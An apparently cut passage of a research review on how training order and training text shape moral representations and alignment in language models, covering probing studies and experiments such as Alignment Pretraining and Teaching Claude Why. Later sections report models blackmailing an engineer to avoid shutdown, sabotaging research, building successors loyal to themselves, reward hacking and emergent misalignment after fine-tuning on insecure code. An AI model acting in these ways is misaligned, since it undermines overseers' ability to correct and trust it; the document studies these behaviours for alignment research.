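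In *Training curricula and structured representations in human and machine learning*, Dekker (2021) compared people and networks on a task that required combining rules. People did better if they first learned the rules one at a time, but standard networks did not. Networks built from separate modules were affected by the curriculum, and they applied the rules to new combinations more like people did. The difference therefore seems to depend at least partly on how a learner is organised, and not on whether it is biological.

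Order may also matter because people perceive and remember examples imprecisely. In a separate experiment, Dekker found that people learned categories better if they started with prototypes, the typical examples at the centre of each category. A small error can make someone put a borderline example in the wrong category, but a prototype is far enough from the boundary that they would still categorise it correctly.

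These findings weaken the analogy between a child and a standard network trained on shuffled data. A child who learned "don't hit" before any of its exceptions might benefit from that order in a way the network wouldn't. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because networks usually get many more examples than someone in a one-hour experiment, and order affected LeDoux's networks far more when they had little data.

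### When shuffling does as well

A recent result in favour of a staged order comes from *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (Nomura, 2026), which trained small transformers first on piano music, then on poetry and finally on Wikipedia prose. The models were compared on perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. With about 33,000 parameters, the staged models reached a perplexity of 349, 17.5% lower than the 423 reached by models trained only on the prose.

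Much of that gain came from extra training. When Nomura gave the prose-only models about as many training steps as the poetry and prose stages had together, the advantage fell to 5.0%. That comparison didn't count the staged models' training steps on music. In larger models with about 400,000 parameters, the staged version was still 5.5% better when training stopped. But training stopped once a pass improved perplexity by less than 2.5%, so a few more passes might have closed much of the gap.

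Nomura also did not try the stages in reverse or mix the three kinds of data together. The results therefore suggest that music and poetry help a very small model learn prose, but not that they have to come first. Artificial music made from simple rules worked about as well as real performances, but only with three times as much data. The models may therefore have gained general practice with sequences rather than anything specific to music.

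In a small experiment with colours, a network trained with a curriculum learned a worse representation. The network was trained to reproduce colours, with additional loss terms that encouraged it to arrange them in a colour wheel. When training began with only six colours, about a quarter of the runs ended with the colours out of order. Training on all the colours from the start consistently gave a smooth arrangement. The experimenters suspected that the representation had formed around the first six colours in a way that didn't suit the rest. But they changed the additional loss terms at the same time, so the curriculum may not be the only cause.

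Midtraining is already a simple curriculum, and it seems to involve a trade-off. Later training is less likely to overwrite what the model learns from text near the end, but the model also learns less from that text because the learning rate is so low by then. Moving good data to the end could therefore waste some of its effect unless the developer also adjusts the learning rate. Finer control over order can also speed up training. LeDoux describes a 2022 method that uses earlier gradients to choose the next order, and it trained networks on images and text faster than reshuffling did. This doesn't necessarily mean that the networks formed different representations.

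Shuffling is a good default when data are plentiful, every important kind of example keeps appearing, and the only aim is accuracy. Order is more likely to matter when examples are scarce, when an early phase leaves out a distinction the network will need, or when the last phase differs from everything before it. It can also matter when accuracy is unaffected, because what a network learns first may take up more of its activity and have more influence on what it learns next. For example, two models could distinguish cruelty from unfairness equally well, but later training could build on the concept of cruelty in one and unfairness in the other.

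## Which moral distinctions do language models learn from text, and when?

Probes can detect morally loaded words in a language model's activations almost as soon as training begins. A little later, they can also detect moral differences that depend on context. In trained models, researchers have also found separate but overlapping directions for care, fairness, loyalty and other moral concerns. It is harder to show that these directions represent morality rather than something that usually accompanies it, such as an unpleasant tone.

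### Early searches for a moral direction

Early studies used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) applied association tests to embeddings of words and sentences to sort actions into dos and don'ts. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) used embeddings from different periods to predict whether a word was morally relevant, whether it was morally positive or negative, and which moral category it belonged to. For nearly 14,000 English nouns, the predicted moral polarity correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant the words were. The paper presents this as evidence that its method works, but the correlation also suggests that word statistics don't easily separate what is bad from what is unpleasant.

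In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues looked for a moral direction in BERT, an early transformer. They gave it questions such as "Should I lie?" and found the direction along which its representations varied most. This direction accounted for 25.64% of the variation, and a phrase's position along it correlated with people's moral judgments. But the verbs that defined it, such as "steal" and "love", differ in pleasantness as well as morality.

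In *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, Fitz (2023) measured fairness along an axis that summed several contrasts, including one between "it was joyous" and "it was sad". Because the axis included emotional tone, its success in separating fair sentences from unfair ones is weak evidence that the model had a concept of fairness.

### Loaded words first, context later

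To find out when moral distinctions form, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on four sets of sentence pairs at each of the 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, and counted a distinction as readable from the first checkpoint where the probes' average accuracy across the 16 layers reached 70%.

| Distinction | Example of a contrast | First readable | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 | Word counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
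| Moral words | "betrayed" / "greeted" | Step 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Sentiment | "excellent food" / "terrible food" | Step 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral context | lied to "protect" / "humiliate" | Step 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Syntax | "the finished report" / "finished the report" | Step 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

All four distinctions became readable within the first 1% of the model's training. Their order also fits the distributional simplicity bias, since distinctions marked by single words came before those that depend on combinations of words.

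However, the distinctions became readable in exactly the order of the word counter's scores (last column), so the order is little evidence that the network developed some before others. Even if it had developed all four at the same rate, probes would probably have reached 70% sooner on the pairs with more obvious vocabulary.

The order of the last two, syntax and moral context, is also uncertain. Step 5,000 comes from the average of four random splits of the contextual pairs into training and test sets. Two of the splits reached 70% at step 4,000 and the other two at step 7,000, after syntax. The probes also used activations averaged over the whole sentence, which discards much of the word-order information. This may have made syntax seem to appear late, and it could explain why accuracy on both syntax and moral context stopped at 77%. Alternatively, the model may be too small to do better,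 which the same test on larger models could check.

The probes learned from 200 contextual pairs, 50 of each of four kinds. In the first kind, the motive differs, as when someone lies to protect or to humiliate a brother. In the second, the recipient differs, as when a hungry or a wealthy stranger gets the last loaf of bread. In the third, the consequence differs, as when keeping a secret leaves a sister safe or hurt. In the fourth, a person's role or situation differs, as when a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner.

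In the transfer test described earlier, probes trained on three of these kinds averaged 0.848 accuracy on the fourth in the finished model, compared with 0.598 for the word counter. Learning that "humiliate" marks the bad sentence doesn't help in choosing between an innocent prisoner and a guilty one. The probes' transfer accuracy was 0.81 even on the pairs about roles, where the word counter did worst when trained and tested on the same kind.

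Reblitz-Richardson also ran the transfer test at every checkpoint. Accuracy was 0.55 before training, 0.67 at step 2,000 and above 0.70 by step 3,000, and it levelled off near 0.82 at about step 9,000. By this measure, the model began to represent moral context well before step 5,000, so the estimated starting point depends on the test.

The probes could still have been responding to pleasant words, such as "protect" and "safe". The bread example is evidence against this, because its good act contains the unpleasant word "hungry" and its bad act contains the pleasant word "wealthy". A probe that had learned only pleasantness from the other kinds should get such pairs backwards, yet transfer accuracy was at least 0.80 for every kind. This argument assumes that the scoring counted consistently reversed answers as errors, which it did not do for the word counter. The pleasantness of the whole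 scene is harder to rule out, since feeding a hungry stranger is a happier event than feeding a rich one.

Some of the labels are also debatable. A judge who accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner is labeled moral, and a person who gives bread to a wealthy stranger is labeled immoral. The probes may therefore have detected kindness or good outcomes, which often accompany right action but are not the same as it.

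### Are care, fairness and loyalty separate?

Separate probes for the six moral foundations all reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer of OLMo-2 1B by step 3,000. With only 16 test sentences per foundation, the small differences before then don't show which foundation the model learned first. The angles between the probes' directions are more useful, because they show how similar the representations of different foundations are.

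In a middle layer of the finished model, Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine of 0.26 between the six directions. One way to interpret this number is to treat each direction, v, as a mixture of a shared part, m, and a part of its own, u:

vᵢ = √c · m + √(1 − c) · uᵢ

If m and the u's all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the cosine between any two of the six directions is exactly c. A cosine of 0.26 then means that the shared part makes up 26% of each direction's squared length.

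To check whether any six concepts would overlap this much, Reblitz-Richardson built probes the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was only 0.013. Contrasting non-moral concepts with a shared set of 40 neutral sentences raised the average to 0.53, because every direction then included the same departure from neutral text. The moral probes largely avoid this problem because each moral sentence has its own neutral counterpart.

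The non-moral comparison is still too easy a test because tense and topic have little to do with each other, while care and fairness are both moral concerns. Directions for six sports or six emotions might overlap as much as the moral ones do. The low figure of 0.013 shows that the method doesn't automatically produce overlap, but it doesn't show that the overlap is specific to morality.

The overlap formed early in training. The average cosine over the later layers rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. This loosely resembles progressive differentiation. But each direction is estimated from only 32 pairs of sentences, and noise lowers the cosine, so part of the early rise may be due to the estimates becoming more precise.

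Moral Foundations Theory predicts a particular pattern of overlap. It groups care, fairness and liberty as concerns that protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns that bind groups together. If the model were organised in the same way, directions would be closer within each group than between the groups. These are the cosines in the middle layer:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
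|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

The average is 0.265 within the two groups and 0.260 between them, so there is almost no sign of the predicted pattern. But the statistical test could not have reached significance with any data. It ranked the predicted split among the ten possible ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even first place would have given a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The predicted split never ranked higher than fourth, and the p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. This is some evidence against a strong grouping, but the test could easily have missed a weak one.

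*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also found little sign of the predicted groups. It compared five foundations (all but liberty) in seven pretrained models and their seven post-trained versions. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14, as in the table above. In 12 of the 14, sanctity was separate from the other foundations, and fairness was closer to authority than to care. These results don't necessarily mean that the models differ from people, because the grouping also varies between cultures in surveys of human moral attitudes.

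Researchers in both studies chose the categories in advance. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered OLMo-2 7B's activations for moral sentences without using labels, the clusters barely matched the foundations. Agreement was at most 0.032 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Probes can therefore read the foundations from the activations, but the foundations are not the main way moral sentences differ inside the model. Probes might find equally good directions for a quite different list of moral concerns.

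The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated most of the original pairs from hand-written examples, so the probes may have picked up some of its habits in writing about each concern. Reblitz-Richardson therefore estimated the directions again from 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and tested on people. In OLMo-2 7B, the cosine between the original and new directions for the same foundation was only 0.07 to 0.21. This is more than we would expect by chance in 4,096 dimensions, but the model's general response to moral text might explain it. Directions for different foundations within the original dataset were more similar, with an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method. Some of the disagreement between datasets probably comes from having only five vignettes per foundation.

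The overlap results were similar in two larger OLMo models. But all three models come from Ai2 and were trained on comparable, mostly English text, so the similarity is weak evidence about models trained on text from other languages or traditions.

### When two concerns conflict

Moral dilemmas show whether a model builds representations of complicated cases from simpler ones. Reblitz-Richardson used 300 machine-written dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony, which sets care against authority. For each pair of foundations, a probe learned to tell the dilemmas from neutral sentences, which gave a dilemma direction, d. The next step was to measure how much of it lay in the plane formed by the directions of the two foundations, a and b:

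S = (length of the projection of d onto the plane of a and b)²

If d has length 1, S is the share of its squared length that the two foundations account for. For example, if a and b were at right angles and d had a cosine of 0.24 with each, S would be 0.24² + 0.24², or about 0.12.

The share of a dilemma's direction that lay in the plane formed by its two foundations averaged 0.118, taking each dilemma type's best layer. The share was 0.044 for planes formed by two foundations that weren't involved in the dilemma, and would be about 0.001 for a random direction. Dilemma directions were also more similar when they shared a foundation (average cosine 0.273) than when they didn't (0.196). The model therefore seems to represent a dilemma partly in terms of the foundations involved, but about 88% of the direction lies outside their plane.

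Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the part outside the plane represents the conflict itself. The two foundations contribute about equally to the part inside the plane, and on this interpretation the model represents the two concerns as conflicting without favoring either. The evidence is thin. The dilemmas are short narratives, while the single-foundation sentences are plain statements, and further analysis in the same study suggests that much of the part outside the plane reflects this difference in style. We would also expect equal contributions if the text simply mentions both concerns. A better test would compare each dilemma with a story of the same style in which the two concerns support the same choice.

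### What post-training changes

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers more model families, including Llama, Mistral and two generations of Qwen, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, the researchers averaged a model's activations on about 200 vignettes and subtracted the average for vignettes about breaches of social convention, such as bad manners. They then tested whether this direction could separate Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation from comparison posts. This test is harder than classifying matched sentences, and it reduces the risk that the result depends on machine-written text.

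All 35 combinations of pretrained model and foundation passed the test, but the separation was modest, with the two groups of posts between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations apart. In the median model, a labelled post outscored a comparison post about 61% of the time for authority, the most separable foundation, and 56% of the time for loyalty, the least separable. These figures somewhat overstate the separation because they come from each model's best layer, chosen from those where the direction pointed the right way. In the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, the direction pointed the wrong way in 33% of the combinations of layer and foundation.

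The effects of post-training varied by model family. In Llama-3.1-8B, it increased the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations and cut the share of reversed layers to 4%. In Mistral-7B, it increased the separation for sanctity by 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the separation for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. Post-training can therefore make a model's existing moral distinctions easier or harder to read.

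When the researchers pushed a model's activations along the direction for a moral foundation, its answers to a moral questionnaire usually shifted towards that foundation, in proportion to the size of the push. Post-training made this effect much stronger in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but two to four times weaker in the Qwen models. This is good evidence that post-training changed something the models use to answer such questions. The experiment measured only questionnaire answers, so it doesn't show how the models would act.

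The separate directions don't settle whether morality has several distinct parts, as pluralists hold, or whether all wrongs are forms of harm, although the researchers also treat them as support for pluralism. Posts about authority mention bosses and governments, while posts about care mention injuries and grief, so a model could separate the two by subject matter even if it represented wrongness in just one way.

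Pretrained models also seem to contain moral distinctions that their ordinary answers don't reveal. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used an algorithm that searches, without human labels, for a set of "true" and "false" labels that the model can easily predict from one another. On 2,024 claims about everyday morality, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, the labels agreed with people's judgments at least 81% of the time in all four models tested. When asked directly, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance.

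The method worked less well for some kinds of moral judgment than for others. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense cases but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian ones, where the task was to pick the more pleasant of two events. The models may have seen some of these public test questions during pretraining. Even so, the results support the idea that post-training makes some moral distinctions easier to express instead of creating them.

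### Morality or emotional tone?

Wrongdoing is usually unpleasant to read about, so a direction that seems to represent morality might instead represent negative emotion. Neither set of moral directions comes with a decisive test of this. Reblitz-Richardson describes the missing control, which is to build probes in the same way from emotional but non-moral sentences and measure how much their directions overlap with the moral ones.

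In the vignettes used for *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, an automatic sentiment score, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.21 for loyalty, −0.19 for authority and 0.01 for social conventions. Loyalty scored above the conventions and authority below them, so a single shift towards negative language can't explain all five directions. This is only a partial check, because the score depends largely on individual words and would miss much of the emotion in a scene described in neutral language.

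*Value Entanglement* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models respond to moral content as such. It examines how models confuse moral value with other kinds of value, such as grammatical correctness or economic worth. Repeating the tests with morally neutral sentences that varied in pleasantness didn't reproduce the effect on grammatical judgments, so pleasantness alone can't account for it. The economic results were less clear, because pleasantness was also related to the ratings in 8 of the 19 models that had shown the effect.

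Emotional tone still influences models' moral judgments. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), adding positive emotion to a scenario made most models rate it as more morally acceptable, and adding negative emotion had the opposite effect. The shifts were larger in smaller models, so the missing control for tone is especially important for OLMo-2 1B. A good test would include painful events that are nobody's fault, such as a storm that destroys a house, and wrongs described without emotion, such as a clerk altering a figure in a ledger. If the moral directions responded to the altered ledger but not to the storm, we could be much more confident that they represent morality.

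## What happens when the moral content of training text is changed?

Researchers have changed models' training text to test how much the models' moral representations and behaviour depend on it. These changes range from a few fables given to a small model to billions of tokens of stories about AI systems.

### Fables, slogans and Darwin

Reblitz-Richardson started from the OLMo-2 1B checkpoint at step 1,000, when the model was still learning to separate moral words from neutral ones, and fine-tuned three copies. The first was trained on fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen, the second on short statements generated from templates, such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third on text by Darwin, as a non-moral control.

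After training, probe accuracy in each copy's best layer was 0.740 for the fables, 0.750 for the statements and 0.750 for Darwin. By this measure, the model learned no more about morality from the moral text than from Darwin. But each copy trained on only about 2 million tokens, roughly the number in one step of the original pretraining, so the result may not hold for larger amounts of moral text.

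The copies did differ in critical noise, the amount of random noise that makes a probe fail. The model trained on statements had fragile representations at 10 of its 16 layers, compared with 6 for the fables and 7 for Darwin. Its activations were also about 10% smaller, which by itself makes a representation look more fragile. Reblitz-Richardson's correction for scale removed about two thirds of the gap. The fables kept an advantage of 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.91) over the statements, which scored 1.37. The interval barely excludes zero, and with one model per text it doesn't reflect chance differences between training runs.

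Memorisation could plausibly explain the difference. The loss on the statements fell from 5.5 to 1.0, while the loss on the fables fell only from 4.3 to 4.0. A model can learn to complete "Stealing is" from the template, without representing anything that stealing has in common with betrayal. However, training on Darwin left the representation about as robust as training on the fables did, so the fables' moral content had no visible benefit. Templates on any subject might do the same damage, and training a fourth copy of the model on statements like "Copper is a metal" would test this.

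### Stories about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the text from the beginning of training to test whether a model learns how to behave from descriptions of AI systems in its training text. If the text often describes AI systems as deceptive, a model asked to act as an AI assistant might predict that such an assistant deceives. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, with misalignment meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend.

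The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model got the ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove text about AI and about menacing non-human characters. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's. The documents, which included news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, explained why the AI system had rejected the alternative.

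The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions, about 2,800 of each kind per question, and held out the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

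| Training text | Questions matched by documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models choose worse, because it improved on both sets of questions without any specially written text. The added stories of misbehaving AI are much weaker evidence. They raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points on the matched questions and had no effect on the others. That increase could be chance, because each run took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip and the researchers couldn't repeat the runs with different random starts.

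The effect of the well-behaved stories is far too large for that, and it carried over to situations that the stories didn't cover. But the held-out questions weren't very different from the matched ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets from writing about AI safety, and each question offered one responsible action and one that would help an AI system gain resources or avoid shutdown. A model could do well on both sets just by learning which kind of option the AI character picks in documents like these.

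The results also don't show that the models formed different moral concepts. All four might have distinguished honesty from deception equally well and differed only in whether they predicted that an AI system would be honest or deceptive. Tice and colleagues released the models, so other researchers could check this with probes.

### What survives further training

All four models then had the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the models also had a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories of good behavior chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

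After post-training, the model trained on stories of misbehaving AI behaved better than the ordinary model, although it had started out worse. This resembles the finding that models trained on some toxic text are easier to steer away from toxicity, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation. Post-training made the model trained on stories of well-behaved AI slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to the safety examples used in post-training, which mainly covered toxic language and dangerous requests rather than deception or the pursuit of power.

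The stories also had an effect when the researchers added them only during midtraining, which was the last 9% of training, or in a short extra stage at the very end. Before post-training, these late additions changed the models' choices more than stories spread over the whole run did. After post-training, the models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when stories were added throughout and 15.2% when they were added only at the very end, though the late version used about a tenth as many stories. The most recent examples often have the most influence, and raising the learning rate again at the start of midtraining would have helped the late text take effect.

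Adding the stories late also reduced general ability less than including them throughout. The average score on seven standard tests was 0.49 for the ordinary model, 0.47 for both late versions and 0.45 for the version with stories throughout. *Announcing Geodesic Research* says the group that ran the study is moving away from full pretraining runs because midtraining "can do the job".

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tried the same documents on a stronger model and used a wider range of tests. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the stories of good behavior, another on the same amount of the stories of misbehavior, and a third on neither. All three copies then learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces whatever earns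 a high score. The tasks were mainly mathematics and coding, and the researchers left out safety training on purpose.

On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps, especially on the held-out set. On seven tests of open-ended answers, the two kinds of story mostly had similar effects. The copy trained on stories about well-behaved AI systems was less likely to blackmail someone, but the copy trained on stories about misbehaving ones did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy trained without stories on all seven tests, so training on stories about the subject may have helped regardless of how the AI systems in them behaved. In tests where the model acted on its own, including coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the averages for the three copies did not differ significantly.

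These results support the objection that multiple-choice questions exaggerate the effect. They don't refute the original study, because the two setups differed. The original study used no reinforcement learning, and OpenAI used fewer documents and didn't mix them with other text. But the results make it hard to argue that stories of this kind alone determine how a capable model acts.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

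A small amount of bad training data can change a model's behaviour on subjects the data doesn't cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this effect from a better-known problem, in which fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. With emergent misalignment, the model's answers to ordinary questions get worse too.

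Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared, although the text was nearly identical. The models evidently learned from what the examples implied about their author.

One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that bad examples strengthen a malicious one. An invented example shows why gradient descent might prefer this to a narrower change. Suppose that two quantities inside a model affect how insecure its code is. One is how malicious a character it plays, which adds 3 to the insecurity for each unit, and the other is a habit specific to code, which adds 1. The training examples require a total increase of 1. Gradient descent changes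 each quantity in proportion to its effect, so the malicious character rises by 0.3 and the habit by 0.1:

(3 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.1) = 1

Nine tenths of the change comes from the character, which also affects the model's answers to everything else. Learning only the habit would take a change of 1, about three times as large as the combined change of √(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.32. But if the code comes from a security course, playing a malicious character no longer helps the model predict it, so the model learns only the habit.

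Several findings fit this account. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Anna Soligo's group in which models trained on different narrow datasets shifted in nearly the same direction in activation space. The group later argued that models learn the broad solution because it is easier for the optimiser to find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the narrow examples equally well without the model becoming broadly misaligned, and found no strong cases. They could also use a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answer would become, so some of the pattern was already present.

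The most direct evidence comes from interventions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of directions, shared by four unrelated kinds of bad example, in a model that had not been fine-tuned. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any bad examples, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects made broad misalignment worse. We would expect this if varied examples push a model towards a general rule, as they did in the in-context regression experiments.

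The cause is still disputed. Other researchers emphasise the intent or context that the data imply, or properties of the training process. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured rates of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and they don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The explanations may be partly compatible, since implied intent could activate the malicious character.

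O'Brien, a co-author of *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained the models on risky advice. So far, this counts against the idea that what a model learns about AI systems determines which character it plays.

More specific documents have worked better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which learning to reward hack, or get a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task, made models broadly misaligned. The effect disappeared when the researchers first trained the models on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad character. Young describes a similar approach with a 120-billion-parameter model. The midtraining documents explained that AI systems can be misaligned in a specially marked mode but behave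 well outside it, and later misalignment could be confined to that mode. In both cases, the documents changed how the model interpreted the bad examples.

Training for good behaviour can generalise in the same way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report that the improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour.

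### Teaching the reasons

If a model infers a character from its training examples, it may matter whether those examples explain why an action is right. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after finding that the company's Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when tempted to.

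The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI assistant resists similar temptations, but this only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant in these transcripts still resisted, but it usually explained its ethical reasons. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

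Another dataset put the user in the dilemma instead. The user asks for advice about a situation where breaking a rule would achieve something worthwhile, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. Three million tokens of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens of the improved temptation transcripts. The model also did better on a broader set of tests, which is good evidence that it hadn't just learned to recognise the temptations.

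These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasons, though. The instructions also encouraged honesty, openness and respect for rules, so the improved transcripts differed in attitude as well as explanation. The most important step in making the advice dataset was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Such a rewrite could improve an answer in many ways besides giving better reasons.

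Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on both documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably and explain their decisions. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, but Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's tasks had no safety content.

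The model may still have learned something tied to a particular character. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude. If a model had learned that sabotage is wrong and acted on that knowledge, the name should not affect its behavior.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested more cleanly whether an explanation changes what a model learns from the same examples. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the model's supposed values. In the first copy's documents, the model prefers certain cheeses because they are affordable, and in the second copy's, it prefers the same cheeses because they are American. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as for cream cheese over Brie. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art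 and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Since the conversations were identical, this difference must have come from the earlier documents.

They then applied the method to scenarios in which an AI agent learns that a company may replace it and can do harm to prevent this. Training on documents about the model's principles, and then on example conversations, reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training only on example conversations that included written reasoning reduced it to 48% and 14%. But with many more conversations, the second model did about as well without the documents, so the main benefit of the documents may be that developers need fewer examples.

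Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared three versions of the principles, all containing the same five rules. One had only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added enough detailed sub-rules to match the length of the version with explanations. The explanations and the sub-rules both reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm. In one model, such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with the explanations and to 12% with the sub-rules. This supports teaching reasons, but it doesn't show that detailed rules are useless.

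In October 2026, OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five underlying values. The change is meant to let models use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and said it was exploring training methods to help them internalise the principles.

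### Raising a model instead of training it

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose building values into the whole of pretraining. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, they argue that developers now teach a model skills first and add values afterwards, which makes the values easy to remove. They would rewrite the training text so that a model acquires skills and values together, somewhat as a child does.

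They propose training text that reflects the chosen values from the first token. All of it would be written from the point of view of a single "I", so that *Moby Dick* would begin with "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*". It would present facts as experiences, often in conversation with a teacher, a friend or a grandfather who explains why kindness matters. The material would start with simple definitions of honesty, move on to historical cases of corruption and their consequences, and end with dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

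Rewriting that much text would require an existing language model. Aydin and colleagues accept that such a model's own values are easy to subvert, but argue that nobody would be trying to do so while it prepared the text. They also acknowledge that someone has to choose the values, and that customers may prefer a neutral model they can adapt. They report no experiment, so their central claim that values learned this way would be harder to remove is untested.

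Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, add a way to check the values. They represent each value as a property that an action either violates or satisfies, and give it a priority. To compare two actions, a program counts each action's violations at the highest priority level and selects the one with fewer. If the counts are equal, it moves to the next level. Some properties can also be strict, which rules out any action that violates them if an alternative exists.

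In their example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth violates the protection of life (priority 100), while lying violates truthfulness (priority 50). The actions already differ at level 100, so the program selects the lie. Nobody had to write an exception for lies that save lives, and the program still records that the lie violated truthfulness. If two actions have the same violations at every level, the program reports that it can't decide. Drechsler and Plump suggest turning such cases and conflicts into progressively harder training examples, which would supply part of the ordered curriculum.

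The priorities only rank the properties, so a single violation at level 100 outweighs any number at lower levels. The result therefore depends heavily on how serious a risk must be to count as a violation. The program also needs as input whether an action is manipulative or dangerous, and most of the difficulty is in recognising this in ordinary language. Drechsler and Plump wrote a small demonstration program but did not train a model.

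### Does starting early help?

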